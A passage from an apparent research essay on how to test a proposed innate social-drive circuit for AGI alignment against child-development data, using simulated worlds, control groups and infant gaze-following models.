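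Averages also hide how a skill develops. Imagine ten children who each start helping overnight, the first at 10 months, the next at 11, and the last at 19. The group's average rate of helping rises by ten percentage points a month, just as it would if all ten children improved gradually and in step. Sudden starts would fit an innate switch, while gradual improvement would fit slow learning. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring the same children repeatedly, but such data are scarcer and more expensive because families drop out and children get used to the test.

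Head-mounted cameras record the experience the learner gets. For SAYCam, three babies wore a camera for about two hours a week from age 6 months to about 32 months, producing more than 400 hours of video. BabyView follows more children, up to age five, at home and in a preschool. Its first release, in 2024, contained 493 hours. Its cameras have a taller field of view, and motion sensors record head movement.

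Byrnes has not measured how often his proposed circuit would fire while someone is attending to the child, but these recordings could be used to estimate it. A researcher could count how often a person in view is facing the child. If people face the child in 70 per cent of encounters at six months and 40 per cent at two years, the simulated companions should face the learner at the same rates at those ages. Without this constraint, the programmer could get almost any balance of the two motives by choosing how often companions look at the learner.

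The cameras point away from the child, so they do not show the child's expression. The three SAYCam babies had researchers for parents, so we can't assume their homes were typical.

### Children raised with little care

Ordinary childhoods differ too little to show which surroundings a drive depends on, so researchers have studied children in institutions, where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after many children, with little time for each. The strongest evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania. Its researchers assessed 136 institutionalised children aged 6 to 31 months and randomly assigned half to foster families, which the project recruited and paid. The other half received the usual care. A third group had always lived with their own families.

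When the children were 42 months old, the project assessed attachment, the bond in which a child looks to a particular adult for safety. Smyke and colleagues (2010) classed about 18 per cent of the children in usual care as securely attached, compared with 49 per cent of the fostered children and 65 per cent of those who had never lived in an institution. Almas and colleagues (2012) reported teachers' ratings of social skills when the children were eight. Children who had moved to a foster family before 20 months of age were rated as highly as those who had never been in an institution, while children who had moved later were rated no higher than those in usual care.

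To match these results, simulated agents with the same drives should develop poorly among unresponsive caregivers, recover if they move to responsive ones early, and recover less if they move late. This pattern is demanding because it rules out agents whose skills depend only on recent experience, which would recover at any age, and agents whose social behaviour is entirely inborn, which would not develop poorly in the first place.

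Many institutionalised children also approach strangers without the usual caution. Byrnes's sketch of stranger fear might account for this. In the sketch, a child stays afraid until it learns that an adult is safe. A child who meets dozens of harmless adults on changing shifts could learn that new adults in general are safe. Byrnes did not design the sketch for such children, so the prediction is independent of the data on them.

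Deprivation affected IQ as well as social life. At 54 months, average IQ was about 81 for the fostered children, about 73 for those in usual care, and 109 for children raised in their own families. A general delay in learning might explain some of the social differences. The project assigned children to foster care at random, but the age at which a child moved depended on the child's age when the project began. The evidence for the 20-month boundary is therefore weaker than the evidence that fostering helped.

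### Using differences between people

All these data describe groups. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) plans to use differences between individuals. He believes personalities vary because the strengths of innate drives and reflexes differ between people, and he wants to reconcile this idea with the "voluminous literature" on personality. He considers the project directly relevant to AGI because some people sincerely seek the truth while others say what their listeners want to hear, and a developer needs to know which innate settings lead to which kind of adult. He compares genes to an AGI's source code and an adult's dispositions to the trained model. He thinks culture matters too, but no detailed account of the genetic part exists.

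*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a blog series by Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes a similar idea. It describes the mind as a set of competing drives, and its long-term goal is to measure whether one person's fear is stronger than their thirst, and by how much.

Byrnes's plan is theoretical so far, but it suggests an experiment. A programmer could create several hundred agents with the same circuit and slightly different settings, raise them in similar worlds, and measure the same six behaviours in each. The programmer could then compare the correlation between each of the 15 pairs of behaviours with the human one. If only two or three settings vary, there is little room to adjust all 15 correlations at once, so a design that matches the average child's behaviour could easily fail to match the correlations.

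Byrnes himself points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that, in his experience, compassion and the wish for approval vary somewhat independently between people. This seems to contradict his proposal that one circuit produces both, because people with a strong circuit should have plenty of both motives and people with a weak one little of either. He again answers that it matters when the circuit fires. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who reacts when someone looks her in the eye but barely reacts to a person at the edge of her vision or a voice in the distance. She would learn to want admiration more than she learns compassion.

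A toy calculation, which is not his, shows what this explanation requires. Suppose that each day someone looks straight at a person 20 times, with a stimulus strength of 1, and the person merely notices somebody 60 times, with a strength of 0.3. The person's arousal each time is the stimulus strength times a personal sensitivity, minus a cut-off of 0.1, with a minimum of zero. Adding up the arousal gives a crude measure of how much training each motive gets.

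| Person | Sensitivity | Approval | Compassion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.6 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Low arousal | 0.4 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 | 5 |
| High arousal, avoids most eye contact | 1.0 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 0.4 |

The third row follows Byrnes's tentative explanation of why many autistic people seem to care less about admiration but have fairly typical compassion. He suggests that they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, but respond readily to people they only glimpse or overhear.

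The second row matches a prediction he makes in a footnote that people with constitutionally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should tend to have a stronger drive for status relative to compassion. He says he has not checked it and that it is "not a strong prediction", because many other factors are probably involved. In the calculation, the prediction also depends on weak stimuli failing to register, which the circuit as he describes it does not require. Without the cut-off, lower sensitivity would shrink both totals by the same proportion and the ratio would not change.

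Even so, this loosely held prediction is a better test than the independence of the two motives, because Byrnes already had that independence in mind when he worked out the explanation. The prediction will be awkward to test in people. It concerns brief surges of arousal in response to a person, which Byrnes expects pupil size to track on a scale of about a second and skin conductance to track more slowly. Bodily measures of arousal often correlate only weakly with each other, so pupil size and skin conductance could give different results. Ortiz and Raine (2004) found in a meta-analysis that antisocial children tend to have a low resting heart rate. This is in the predicted direction, but the finding is about resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour, not brief surges of arousal and a wish for status.

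Personality also depends on more than drive strengths. Slime Mold Time Mold expects people to differ in how readily they explore and in the rules by which their drives compete. In twin and family studies, genes account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in personality, so the agents need different upbringings as well as different settings.

### A sample comparison sheet

A first sheet might contain the six measures below. Researchers could use gaze following and simple helping to adjust the agents, and hide the other four measures from whoever makes the adjustments. They would set the pass marks before the first training run.

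| Measure | Human figure | Counterpart in the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze following | Faster and more accurate at 12–15 months than at 6–9 | How quickly and how often it looks where a companion looks, at two stages of training | Can develop without a social drive |
| Still face | Less smiling and looking, more distress, and only partial recovery when play resumes | Estimated value and behaviour while a companion freezes and afterwards | Any interrupted reward could cause the initial reaction |
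| Simple helping | 22 of 24 children helped at least once at 18 months | Fetches what a companion has dropped, but not what it has thrown away | Children may just like joining in, and praise increases early helping |
| Costly helping | Harder than simple helping at both 18 and 30 months | Food it will give up to spare a companion a shock | Gives a ranking, with no amount to match |
| Early neglect | Secure attachment in 18% in usual care, 49% in foster care and 65% in their own families | Seeks out a familiar caregiver when in danger, after neglect, a move or ordinary care | Neglect also slowed learning in general |
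| Arousal and status | None yet; Byrnes predicts more status-seeking relative to compassion at low arousal | Food it gives up for approval, divided by food it gives up out of sympathy, at several arousal settings | Measures of human arousal disagree |

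## Building a world in which social development can happen

Each measure on the comparison sheet requires the simulated world to have certain features. For example, companions need faces that can freeze, and agents must get hungry for giving up food to be a sacrifice. Existing platforms have some of these features, but none of those described below has them all.

### What the world must contain

| Feature | What it makes possible | Drive it helps to test |
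|---|---|---|
| Bodies that get hungry, cold and hurt | Suffering, and help that costs something | Sympathy |
| Faces, voices and a visible direction of gaze | Telling how others feel and whom they are attending to | Sympathy and the wish for approval |
| A caregiver | Comfort, praise and neglect | Attachment and the wish for approval |
| At least two peers | Friendship, rivalry and comparison | The friend-or-enemy setting, and envy |
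| Unequal strength, and ways to hurt others for no gain | Bullying and restraint | Spite and the drive to feel feared |
| Private knowledge and places out of sight | Lying, and helping or harming in secret | The wish for approval, as distinct from sympathy |
| A long childhood | Habits and relationships that build up slowly | Any drive that works through learning |

Programmers have to build every signal on this list. Hahm points out in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* that physical signals such as odours and sound waves do not exist in a simulation by default. A learner can hear a companion cry for help only if someone has given the companion a way to make sounds and the learner a way to hear them.

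If an agent's face always shows its true feeling, it can't fake a smile, but if agents control their faces completely, expressions may stop giving the learner any information. One compromise is to blend the real feeling with the one the agent wants to show, for example as 0.7 × real + 0.3 × intended. An agent that feels −0.6 but tries to look as happy as possible (+1) then shows 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.12, which looks almost neutral. To lie about facts, an agent also needs a way to point and knowledge its companion lacks, such as which of two boxes contains food.

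Secrecy helps to separate sympathy from the desire for approval. An agent that helps out of sympathy should pull the lever whether or not anyone is watching, while one that wants approval should pull it more often in front of others. The contrast may be weak, because an agent that enjoys imagined approval, as Byrnes thinks people do, might also help in secret. The experimenter can therefore vary how often secrets are discovered. More frequent discovery should increase secret help from an agent that wants approval, but not from one with sympathy alone.

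The learner should start out weaker than its caregiver and end up stronger than everyone around it because, as with the linked pendulums, a drive that leads equals to cooperate may lead a stronger agent to dominate weaker ones.

### Simple worlds and rich ones

Simple worlds make the causes of an agent's behavior easy to trace. In the food-sharing worlds, researchers could calculate in advance how much weight the agent had to give its partner's hunger before it would share, because it could only eat the food or pass it to its partner. But an agent with only those two choices cannot comfort a frightened companion or invent a game.

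In a three-dimensional house with toys and other children, it might do both, and the researcher would have more explanations to rule out. An agent that sits beside a crying companion may be sympathetic, but it may also be trying to keep warm, or it may have learned that adults bring food to whoever is crying.

Researchers can start with a grid and add one feature at a time until they reach the house, repeating the experiment after each addition. If helping disappears when expressions become harder to read, the new expressions are the likely cause. If researchers started with the house and helping did not appear, they would not know which feature was responsible.

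### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot is the largest collection of simple social worlds. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios. Groups of agents train together in a world and then meet bots they have never encountered. This would be a good way to check whether kindness extends to strangers.

One of the worlds, Daycare, is already a small model of parenting. The parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat both kinds of fruit. The child can reach only the shrubs and eat only one kind. The child can't tell trees from shrubs, and the parent can't tell the two fruits apart, so the child has to show what it wants. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward.

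The tantrum rule gives the parent a selfish reason to feed the child. A researcher testing sympathy could delete the rule, put the proposed circuit in the parent, and see whether the child still gets fed. Daycare also includes two ready-made parents that are crude versions of good care and neglect. One follows the child around and picks whatever fruit it reaches for, and the other ignores the child.

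Agents in most Melting Pot worlds see an image of 88 by 88 pixels, which covers nine squares ahead, one behind and five to each side, so they can act out of each other's sight. In a berry-growing world called Allelopathic Harvest, a player's colour shows which berry it last planted and so serves as a simple reputation. But each figure is only eight pixels wide, which leaves little room for a facial expression. In Daycare, both players receive a number showing how long it has been since the child last ate.

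### MIMo and its caregiver

MIMo, short for multimodal infant model, offers a much more detailed body. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) adds growth from birth to 24 months. MIMo's size follows measurements of real infants, and each body part's strength increases with its volume. It has touch, balance, a sense of its own posture, and two eyes whose sight sharpens with age. The programmer can also delay its signals to imitate slow nerves. MIMo lifts its head at a younger age than real babies do when its muscles are at full power, though it doesn't have to learn the movement first.

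López and colleagues listed hearing, smell, pain and social partners as future additions. Much of the work with MIMo is still about movement. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), for example, MIMo lies alone on a flat surface and rolls over.

*Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) gives the simulated infant MIMo a caregiver. An actor in a motion-capture suit held and stroked a newborn-sized doll in eight recordings of up to 40 seconds each, and a simulated woman repeats the movements with MIMo in her arms. The software logs whether each touch comes from the caregiver, MIMo itself or something else. To check the simulated touches, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor in paint and looked at where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulation reproduced most of the contact areas but missed touches to the head.

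MIMo is passive in these scenes, and the caregiver moves in the same way whatever MIMo does, so she cannot answer a cry or return a smile. Vaculinova and Hoffmann suggest that both partners could eventually act on their own and respond to each other, which is the minimum needed to study social development.

### Larger worlds and language models

*EVAAA*, the survival benchmark mentioned earlier, models bodily needs well. Its agents can smell as well as see, and they have to manage food, water, temperature and injury in a world that becomes harder in stages. Their reward depends on the state of their own bodies. The benchmark was designed to study how agents look after themselves, so a researcher would have to add a family to it.

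Most social worlds from 2025 and 2026 are designed for language models. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) simulates realistic cities with weather, traffic and pedestrians. An agent can give the command to sit on the nearest chair, and the software works out the steps. Agents can also move one step at a time, so a researcher could in principle put an untrained learner in these cities. But the programmers wrote some social behaviour into the agents' logic, such as keeping a polite distance from others, which agents in a developmental test would need to learn for themselves.

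Other projects have larger populations or run longer. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes Project Sid, which put 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft, each connected to ChatGPT. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* runs agents together continuously for weeks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier simulated town where 25 agents kept daily routines and gossiped, and some cooperated or deceived others. Their language models had learned from human writing, so the agents behaved socially from the start. That makes them poor substitutes for newborns, but they might make good caregivers.

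### How long is a childhood?

A rough calculation shows how much experience a simulated childhood needs. If a child is awake for an average of ten hours a day, which is an assumption, its first two years contain 730 × 10 = 7,300 waking hours, or about 26 million seconds. The number of steps depends on how much time each one represents:

| Steps per second | Basis for the rate | Steps in two years |
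|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple grid world | 26 million |
| 10 | Byrnes's estimate of how often attention moves | 263 million |
| 200 | MIMo's standard physics step of 5 milliseconds | 5.3 billion |

Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps. At ten steps per second, that is nearly four times as much experience as a two-year-old has had. The 20 million steps that Yoshida and Man used in their largest world amount to about eight weeks of experience. The number of steps is therefore not the main obstacle, at least in worlds as simple as Melting Pot's.

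The experience itself is very different, however. An episode of Allelopathic Harvest lasts 2,000 steps, or just over three minutes at this rate, and then the world resets. A billion steps is half a million episodes. The agents also swap positions between episodes, so it is hard for them to build a history with any one companion. A simulated childhood needs the same caregiver and peers throughout, and a world where a quarrel one day still matters the next.

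The learner must also be able to take distant consequences into account. Agapiou and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which makes later reward count for less, to 0.99 per step. At ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 of its value, and one 100 seconds away for about 0.00004. Such an agent has almost no reason to protect a reputation that will matter tomorrow. An innate reward for a smile would affect it strongly because the smile comes at once, so the experiment could exaggerate how much a more far-sighted learner needs the instinct.

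### Who brings up the learner?

A scripted caregiver follows fixed rules, such as feeding the child when it cries. Its behaviour is easy to inspect and repeat, and it can hold a still face for exactly two minutes. But it cannot respond sensibly to anything its programmer did not foresee, and the learner may learn to cry constantly to get food. Agapiou and colleagues made some of their bots more flexible by training a network to perform several basic behaviours, then writing simple rules for switching between them. A caregiver built this way could learn how to carry a child while following a readable rule about when to do it.

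A learned caregiver is an agent that has grown up in the same kind of world. This is closest to human parenting, but the first generation needs a different kind of caregiver. If the parent also has the proposed circuit, a child's kindness may come from its own drive or from its parent's. The researcher can separate the two effects by giving the circuit to only the parent or only the child.

People could operate the caregiver, but they would have to do it in real time. At 7,300 hours per childhood, 20 childhoods with the drive and 20 without would take 292,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. Human operators are more practical for short tests, and they should not know which agents have the drive.

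A language model acting as caregiver could talk, play and adapt to the learner at any hour. If it chose an action every ten seconds, one childhood would take about 2.6 million decisions. The drawback is again its training data, which is full of advice on bringing up considerate children. The model may therefore demonstrate sharing, praise the learner for helping, or hold back a toy until the learner stops hitting. The learner could then become kind without any social instinct, and the researcher might credit the circuit with what the caregiver taught.

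The experimenter can reduce this influence by letting the model choose only from a short list of actions, such as feeding, holding, smiling and moving away. They can also instruct it not to reward the behaviours under test, have someone check the logs for lapses, and test the agent in situations that never came up during its childhood. These precautions can't remove the influence completely, because even the timing of a smile can teach the agent something. Removing all praise would also make the upbringing less like a human one.

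### The same upbringing without the drive

For these reasons, every experiment needs a second group of agents that grow up without the drive. In the simplified formula, the programmer sets k, the strength of the drive, to zero. The world, the caregiver, the bodily rewards, the learning algorithm and the amount of training stay the same. This second group will not necessarily be selfish. In the "pet" experiment in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, an agent helped without any goal of helping.

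Suppose agents help a companion in the following percentages of tests (the figures are invented):

| | Caregiver that only feeds and holds | Language-model caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| With the drive | 40 | 70 |
| Without the drive | 5 | 55 |
| Difference | 35 | 15 |

The drive accounted for only 15 percentage points of the 70 per cent helping rate in agents that had both the drive and a language-model caregiver. Their upbringing would have produced most of the helping anyway. A researcher who raised only these agents might therefore greatly overestimate the circuit's effect.

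Extra reward could also affect learning regardless of what it is for. To control for this, a third group can receive the same amounts of social reward at times copied from another agent's life, so that the reward is unrelated to how their own companions feel. If these agents help as much as those with the real drive, sympathy does not explain the helping.

Agapiou and colleagues similarly compared selfish agents with prosocial ones that shared their rewards. In their version of Cleanup, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. Across all the worlds, however, the prosocial agents did worse on average, partly because shared rewards make it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. Testing a drive in a single world can therefore give misleading results.

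Two agents with the same caregiver may still get different upbringings. An agent with the drive may stay closer and smile more, and a responsive caregiver will then treat it better. This is part of how a drive works in real families, so the main comparison should allow it. To measure the drive's direct effect, the researcher can record the caregiver's behavior with one agent and replay it to another, as Vaculinova and Hoffmann did with their actor, although the recorded caregiver can't respond to the second agent.

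*GlossoGen* (2026) describes a text-based platform where researchers can rewind a simulation, change a message or swap in another agent, and run it again. A simulated nursery with the same functions could start twin agents, one with the drive and one without, from the same first moment, which would help researchers find where their lives diverge.

### Is the world human enough?

A careful control shows what the drive does in the simulation, but not whether the result applies to people. In 2025, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, argued that researchers cannot at present learn about real humans from simulated ones. They would first have to show that the two are similar enough in five respects, which also make a useful checklist:

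| What must correspond | Why it matters | What a simulated childhood could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Control structures, the mechanisms that choose actions | Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour | A circuit based on a theory of the brain, with a learning algorithm that is probably unlike the brain's |
| Environments and bodily experience | Most simulators concentrate on vision, and even a tick senses more than many of them provide | Touch, balance and sight in MIMo; hunger and cold in *EVAAA* |
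| Adaptive histories | Evolution and a lifetime of experience both shape behaviour, and nobody has a full list of innate drives | One proposed set of drives and about two years of experience |
| Social and cultural contexts | Behaviour changes with group size and culture | One caregiver and a few peers |
| Institutions | Courts, schools and laboratories shape how people think | Almost nothing |

Kugele and colleagues illustrate the first point with a pocket watch. After watching its hands for a few hours, a programmer could write a convincing copy in a few lines of code. But the copy would not show what happens when someone tightens the hairspring, because it has no hairspring. They also point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped almost all the connections between them, yet no simulation has come close to reproducing the worm's full range of behaviour.

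This is a strong argument against inferring that humans have Byrnes's circuit from the toddler-like behavior of simulated agents that have it. It is much weaker against the claim that the circuit makes agents help each other in a particular simulated world. Agents with and without the circuit have the same unrealistic bodies, surroundings and caregiver, so these shared features cannot explain an average difference between the groups. Unlike the copied watch, the circuit also has internal parts that a researcher can adjust. Each adjustment leads to a prediction that the researcher could compare with human data, although a match would still be indirect evidence.

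Kugele and colleagues recommend a more incremental method. Researchers build simple agents with bodily needs, called animats, and gradually make the world harder, adding only as much complexity to the agent as it needs to cope. They judge an animat by how well it meets its own needs, not by whether it resembles a person. The method suits the early stages of this test, but an animat can meet its own needs without being kind, so the comparison with children is still necessary.

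Researchers can then use the checklist to limit their claims. The lack of institutions does little harm to a comparison with how 18-month-olds fetch dropped pegs, because children that age have no experience of schools or courts, although Kugele and colleagues do count the home as a cultural institution. The lack would matter far more if someone used the same agents to predict how adults treat strangers.

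## Learning from models of infant social skills

Researchers in developmental robotics try to build robots and simulated infants that start with a few innate preferences and learn skills through experience, as children do. According to Asada, Hosoda and colleagues (2009) in *Cognitive Developmental Robotics*, the field aims to construct human abilities in order to understand how they develop. Other roboticists mainly want better robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that they can take useful mechanisms from infancy without following a child's developmental schedule.

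Several of these models learn behaviour that looks like a social instinct, although nobody built in a drive for it. The main example is gaze following, which human infants develop in stages between about 6 and 18 months.

### A simulated infant that learns to follow gaze

In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) tested Moore and Corkum's 1994 proposal that babies learn to follow gaze by discovering that an adult's gaze shows them where to find something interesting. This is a simpler explanation than those of some psychologists, who have proposed that babies follow gaze because of an innate module or because they understand that adults mean to communicate.

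In the model, a simulated infant and caregiver face each other, with ten places around them to look at. One place contains something interesting, such as a toy. The toy stays there for at least four quarter-second steps, then has a 50 per cent chance of moving at each step. When it moves, the caregiver has a 75 per cent chance of looking at its new place, and otherwise looks somewhere else at random. The caregiver never reacts to the infant.

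The simulated infant gets a reward of 1 for looking at the toy, 1 for looking at the caregiver's face and 0 for looking at an empty place. It also gets bored, so a toy that gives a reward of 1 at first gives 0.37 one step later and 0.14 the step after that. The reward recovers while the infant looks elsewhere. Without boredom, the infant would get the most reward by staring at the caregiver forever.

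One part of the infant learns when to look away and another learns where to look next. The second part knows which way the caregiver's head is pointing, but only while the infant is looking at the caregiver. Each part stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, it computes

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds 0.0025 × δ to Q(s, a). This is the actor-critic's error from the first section, with values for actions instead of situations. The infant usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries another.

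Suppose the caregiver is looking at place 3. The toy is there about three times in four, and in each other place only about 3 per cent of the time. The infant looks around at random at first, but it finds the toy far more often when it looks at place 3, so the value of looking there rises. It learns the other nine directions in the same way. It comes to follow the caregiver's gaze even though it gets no reward for following gaze itself and has no notion that the caregiver can see.

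The simulated infant first learns to keep returning to the caregiver's face, and only then to look where the caregiver is looking. The model predicts that infants who get bored quickly will learn sooner, because they shift their gaze more often. As some support for this, Triesch and colleagues cite a finding that babies who lost interest in a sight quickly at five months had better social and communicative skills at 13 months.

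The simulated infant's learning depends on how well the caregiver's gaze predicts where the toy is. When the probability that the caregiver looked at the toy fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the infant hardly learned to follow gaze.

### Changing the reward for faces

Triesch and colleagues then changed the rewards to imitate one feature of autism and one of Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that often causes an unusually strong interest in people. They did not intend either version as a full model of the condition.

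| Version | Reward for the face | Reward for the toy | Time looking at the caregiver | Time looking at the toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 49% | 14% |
| Autism-like | −1 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| Williams-like | 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 5% |

The autism-like infant avoided the caregiver's face, so it rarely saw where the caregiver was looking and found the toy mostly by chance. But its stored values showed that it was slowly learning what to do when it did look at the face. This could explain why, in one study, autistic children could follow gaze when asked but seldom did so spontaneously.

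The Williams-like infant failed for the opposite reason. It found the caregiver's face so rewarding that where it looked between glances at the face hardly mattered.

A third change, a delay of up to three steps before each gaze shift, also slowed or prevented learning, because the toy had often moved by the time the infant looked. Richardson and Thomas (2006) took up this point about multiple causes in *The benefits of computational modelling for the study of developmental disorders* and extended the model to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

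The same ambiguity will arise with Byrnes's circuit. If agents with it ignore what their companions are looking at, the social reward may be too weak or too strong, or the problem may be how the agents move their eyes. Researchers should try both lower and higher values of k.

### Do real parents help enough?

Triesch and colleagues chose the probability of 0.75 without data. For *Watch the hands* (2014), Deák, Krasno and colleagues, including Triesch, filmed 35 mothers playing at home with babies aged 3 to 11 months to see what real parents do.

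The films seem to support the theory, although the babies spent only 13 per cent of the time looking at their mother's face. The mothers spent 81 per cent of the time looking at the baby's face, which gives the baby no information about toys. But when a mother was holding a toy, her baby watched it for 47 per cent of the time. When a baby looked at its mother's face while she was looking at a toy, it next looked at that toy about seven times as often as at something interesting elsewhere. For babies under six months, who can barely follow gaze, the ratio was about six to one.

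These useful moments were rare, at about 0.35 a minute for the youngest babies. With the model's learning rate of 0.0025, the value of one correct look takes about 280 tries to get halfway to its final level. Reaching that point for ten directions would take about 2,800 tries, or roughly 130 hours of play. The learning rate was a modeller's choice, so the true figure could be very different. Still, the rarity of these moments may be one reason babies need months to learn.

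The films don't prove that babies learn from gaze. The mothers had been asked to interest their babies in the toys and were usually moving the toys, so the movement may have drawn the babies' eyes. Across all the sessions, Deák and colleagues saw only 12 cases in which a baby followed its mother's gaze with no other cue.

### Nagai's robot

Triesch's model infant received the direction of the caregiver's head as a label. In *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?*, Nagai, Hosoda and Asada instead used camera images to train a robot in joint attention, which means attending to the same object as somebody else. The robot started with an attraction to bright colours, a face detector, and an internal signal that fired whenever it had brought an object near the centre of its view. It had to learn how far to turn its head, given a small picture of the caregiver's face and the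 current angle of its cameras.

The caregiver gave no feedback, and the internal signal fired even when the robot had turned to the wrong object. The robot could still learn because its mistakes were random. Suppose there are five objects and the caregiver is looking at one that is 30 degrees to the left. The robot turns to that object one time in five, and its other turns go in random directions and average out to zero. Its average turn is then 0.2 × 30 = 6 degrees to the left. When the caregiver looks to the right, the average is 6 degrees to the right. A neural network can learn from this small difference. As the network controls more of the turns, more of them end at the correct object and the difference grows.

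Even with ten objects, the robot reached a high success rate, after at first choosing the right one only one time in ten. The training took place in simulation, using 125 examples recorded with the real robot and a human caregiver. The robot seemed to pass through the stages psychologists have described in infants at 6, 12 and 18 months. It began by looking at any bright object, then found the caregiver's object if it was already in view, and finally turned to objects that had been out of sight. However, Nagai and colleagues had fixed in advance how quickly the network would take over, so they had partly set the timing of these stages themselves.

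A later robot from Nagai's group, which did get feedback on its errors, learned to follow sideways glances before upward and downward ones, because the faces in its training images varied more from side to side. This gave researchers a prediction to test on children. In *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) showed babies a face surrounded by four objects, with only the eyes moving. Of the time twelve-month-olds spent looking at the objects, 34 per cent was on the correct one when the eyes moved sideways and 18 per cent when the eyes moved up or down. Chance would be 25 per cent. Six-month-olds followed neither kind of glance.

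That fits the robot's order, but the 18-month-olds did no better with vertical glances than the 12-month-olds, so nobody has yet seen the last step. The difference may also arise because babies see more sideways glances. Even so, theories in which babies understand an adult's intentions don't obviously explain it. An unexpected prediction of this kind would support a model of a social drive much more than another match with a known milestone would.

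### Imitation and helping

Imitation can be a by-product too. In Nagai's *Joint Attention Development in Infant-like Robot based on Head Movement Imitation*, the robot starts by tracking a person's face. It has to move its own head to follow the face, so the two movements happen together, and the robot can later turn its head when it sees a person do so. Copying a head turn then often brings the robot's gaze to the object the person is looking at.

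Other models reward imitation more directly. The review *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) describes one that observes a tutor, learns what the tutor's behaviour looks or sounds like, and gets an internal reward when its own actions produce matching sensations. The model needs no praise from the tutor, but its reward for matching is close to an imitation drive.

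Jimmy Baraglia, Nagai and Minoru Asada proposed a mechanism for helping that involves no concern for others. A robot learns from its own actions to predict how an action will continue. If it then sees someone reach for a peg and fall short, it predicts that the hand will hold the peg but sees that the hand is empty. The robot acts to reduce this *prediction error*, the gap between what it predicted and what it sees, which it can do by handing over the peg. The programmers build in the goal of reducing errors, and the robot learns to make the predictions.

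This mechanism fits some of the toddler data uncomfortably well. It could explain why toddlers help most readily by completing an action. It could also explain why two-year-olds' pupils narrow no matter who provides the help, since an agent driven only to make its predictions come true would gain as much from someone else's help as from its own. But the same agent might also help a thief finish a theft, and it should fail the shock-and-lever experiment. The learner there can always predict the shock, so its companion's suffering doesn't surprise it, and it has no reason to give up food to prevent that suffering.

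### The simplest reward that might do the same

The control group in the previous section, which had the same upbringing as the others but no social drive, is not enough for testing a behaviour such as gaze following. If the only other rewards are for food and warmth, agents without the drive have no reason to look at toys and may never learn to follow gaze. The researcher would then attribute gaze following to the social drive, although a liking for interesting sights could also produce it. Each proposed drive therefore needs a further comparison with agents that have the simplest non-social reward that might lead to the same behaviour.

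| Behaviour | Proposed social drive | Simpler reward to try | Test that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze following | Pleasure in sharing attention | Interesting sights | The caregiver starts looking at empty places; an agent that only wants sights should stop following |
| Fetching dropped objects | Sympathy | Fewer prediction errors | The companion drops things so regularly that the agent expects it; an agent that only dislikes surprises should stop helping |

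Defenders of social instincts can reasonably reply that such models often get their social structure from the programmer. Triesch's simulated infant finds faces rewarding from the start, and its caregiver looks at exactly the things it likes. Triesch and colleagues regard the liking for faces as helpful but not strictly necessary. In a reply to commentators, also called *Gaze following*, they agreed that the model leaves out both the layout of space and the way a moving head can draw attention by itself. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020) later reintroduced a social component in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*. They found that the most plausible of their simulated infants was one whose internal state rose in response to communicative cues.

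The caregiver's helpfulness also needs an explanation. Real parents wave toys at babies partly because they enjoy the baby's delight, so building a helpful caregiver into Triesch's model may only move the social instinct from the child to the parent. The model's success is therefore poor evidence that babies have no social instincts. It does suggest that an inborn interest in faces, much like Byrnes's social attention reflex, could lead to gaze following without a separate instinct for it.

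Researchers can measure how much a model's learning depends on its caregiver. *Physical AI* recommends recording the tutor's effort when evaluating a robot that learns from people. In Triesch's simulated world, an experimenter could lower the probability that the caregiver looks at the toy from 0.9 to 0.1 in small steps and record when each kind of agent stops learning. If agents with the social drive still learn at 0.3, while agents with only a preference for interesting sights need at least 0.7, the drive makes up for a less helpful caregiver. If both need at least 0.7, the drive adds nothing to this skill in that world.

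The range should include what real caregivers do, and Vaculinova and Hoffmann's recorded caregiver is a step towards better data. When they replayed the same holds with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's, the older infant received more of its touches on the torso and fewer on the legs, because it no longer nestled in the caregiver's arms the same way. Identical care can give infants with different bodies different experiences, so agents being compared need the same body as well as the same caregiver.

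If the simpler reward produces the behaviour as well as the social drive does, the behaviour is no longer evidence for the drive. The drive may still exist, since a child could have both. A simpler reward might explain both gaze following and simple helping, so it makes sense to use these behaviours only for adjusting the agents, as the sample comparison sheet does. Helping that requires a sacrifice is a better test of sympathy, provided the companion has nothing to offer in return.

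## Raising animals and artificial agents alike

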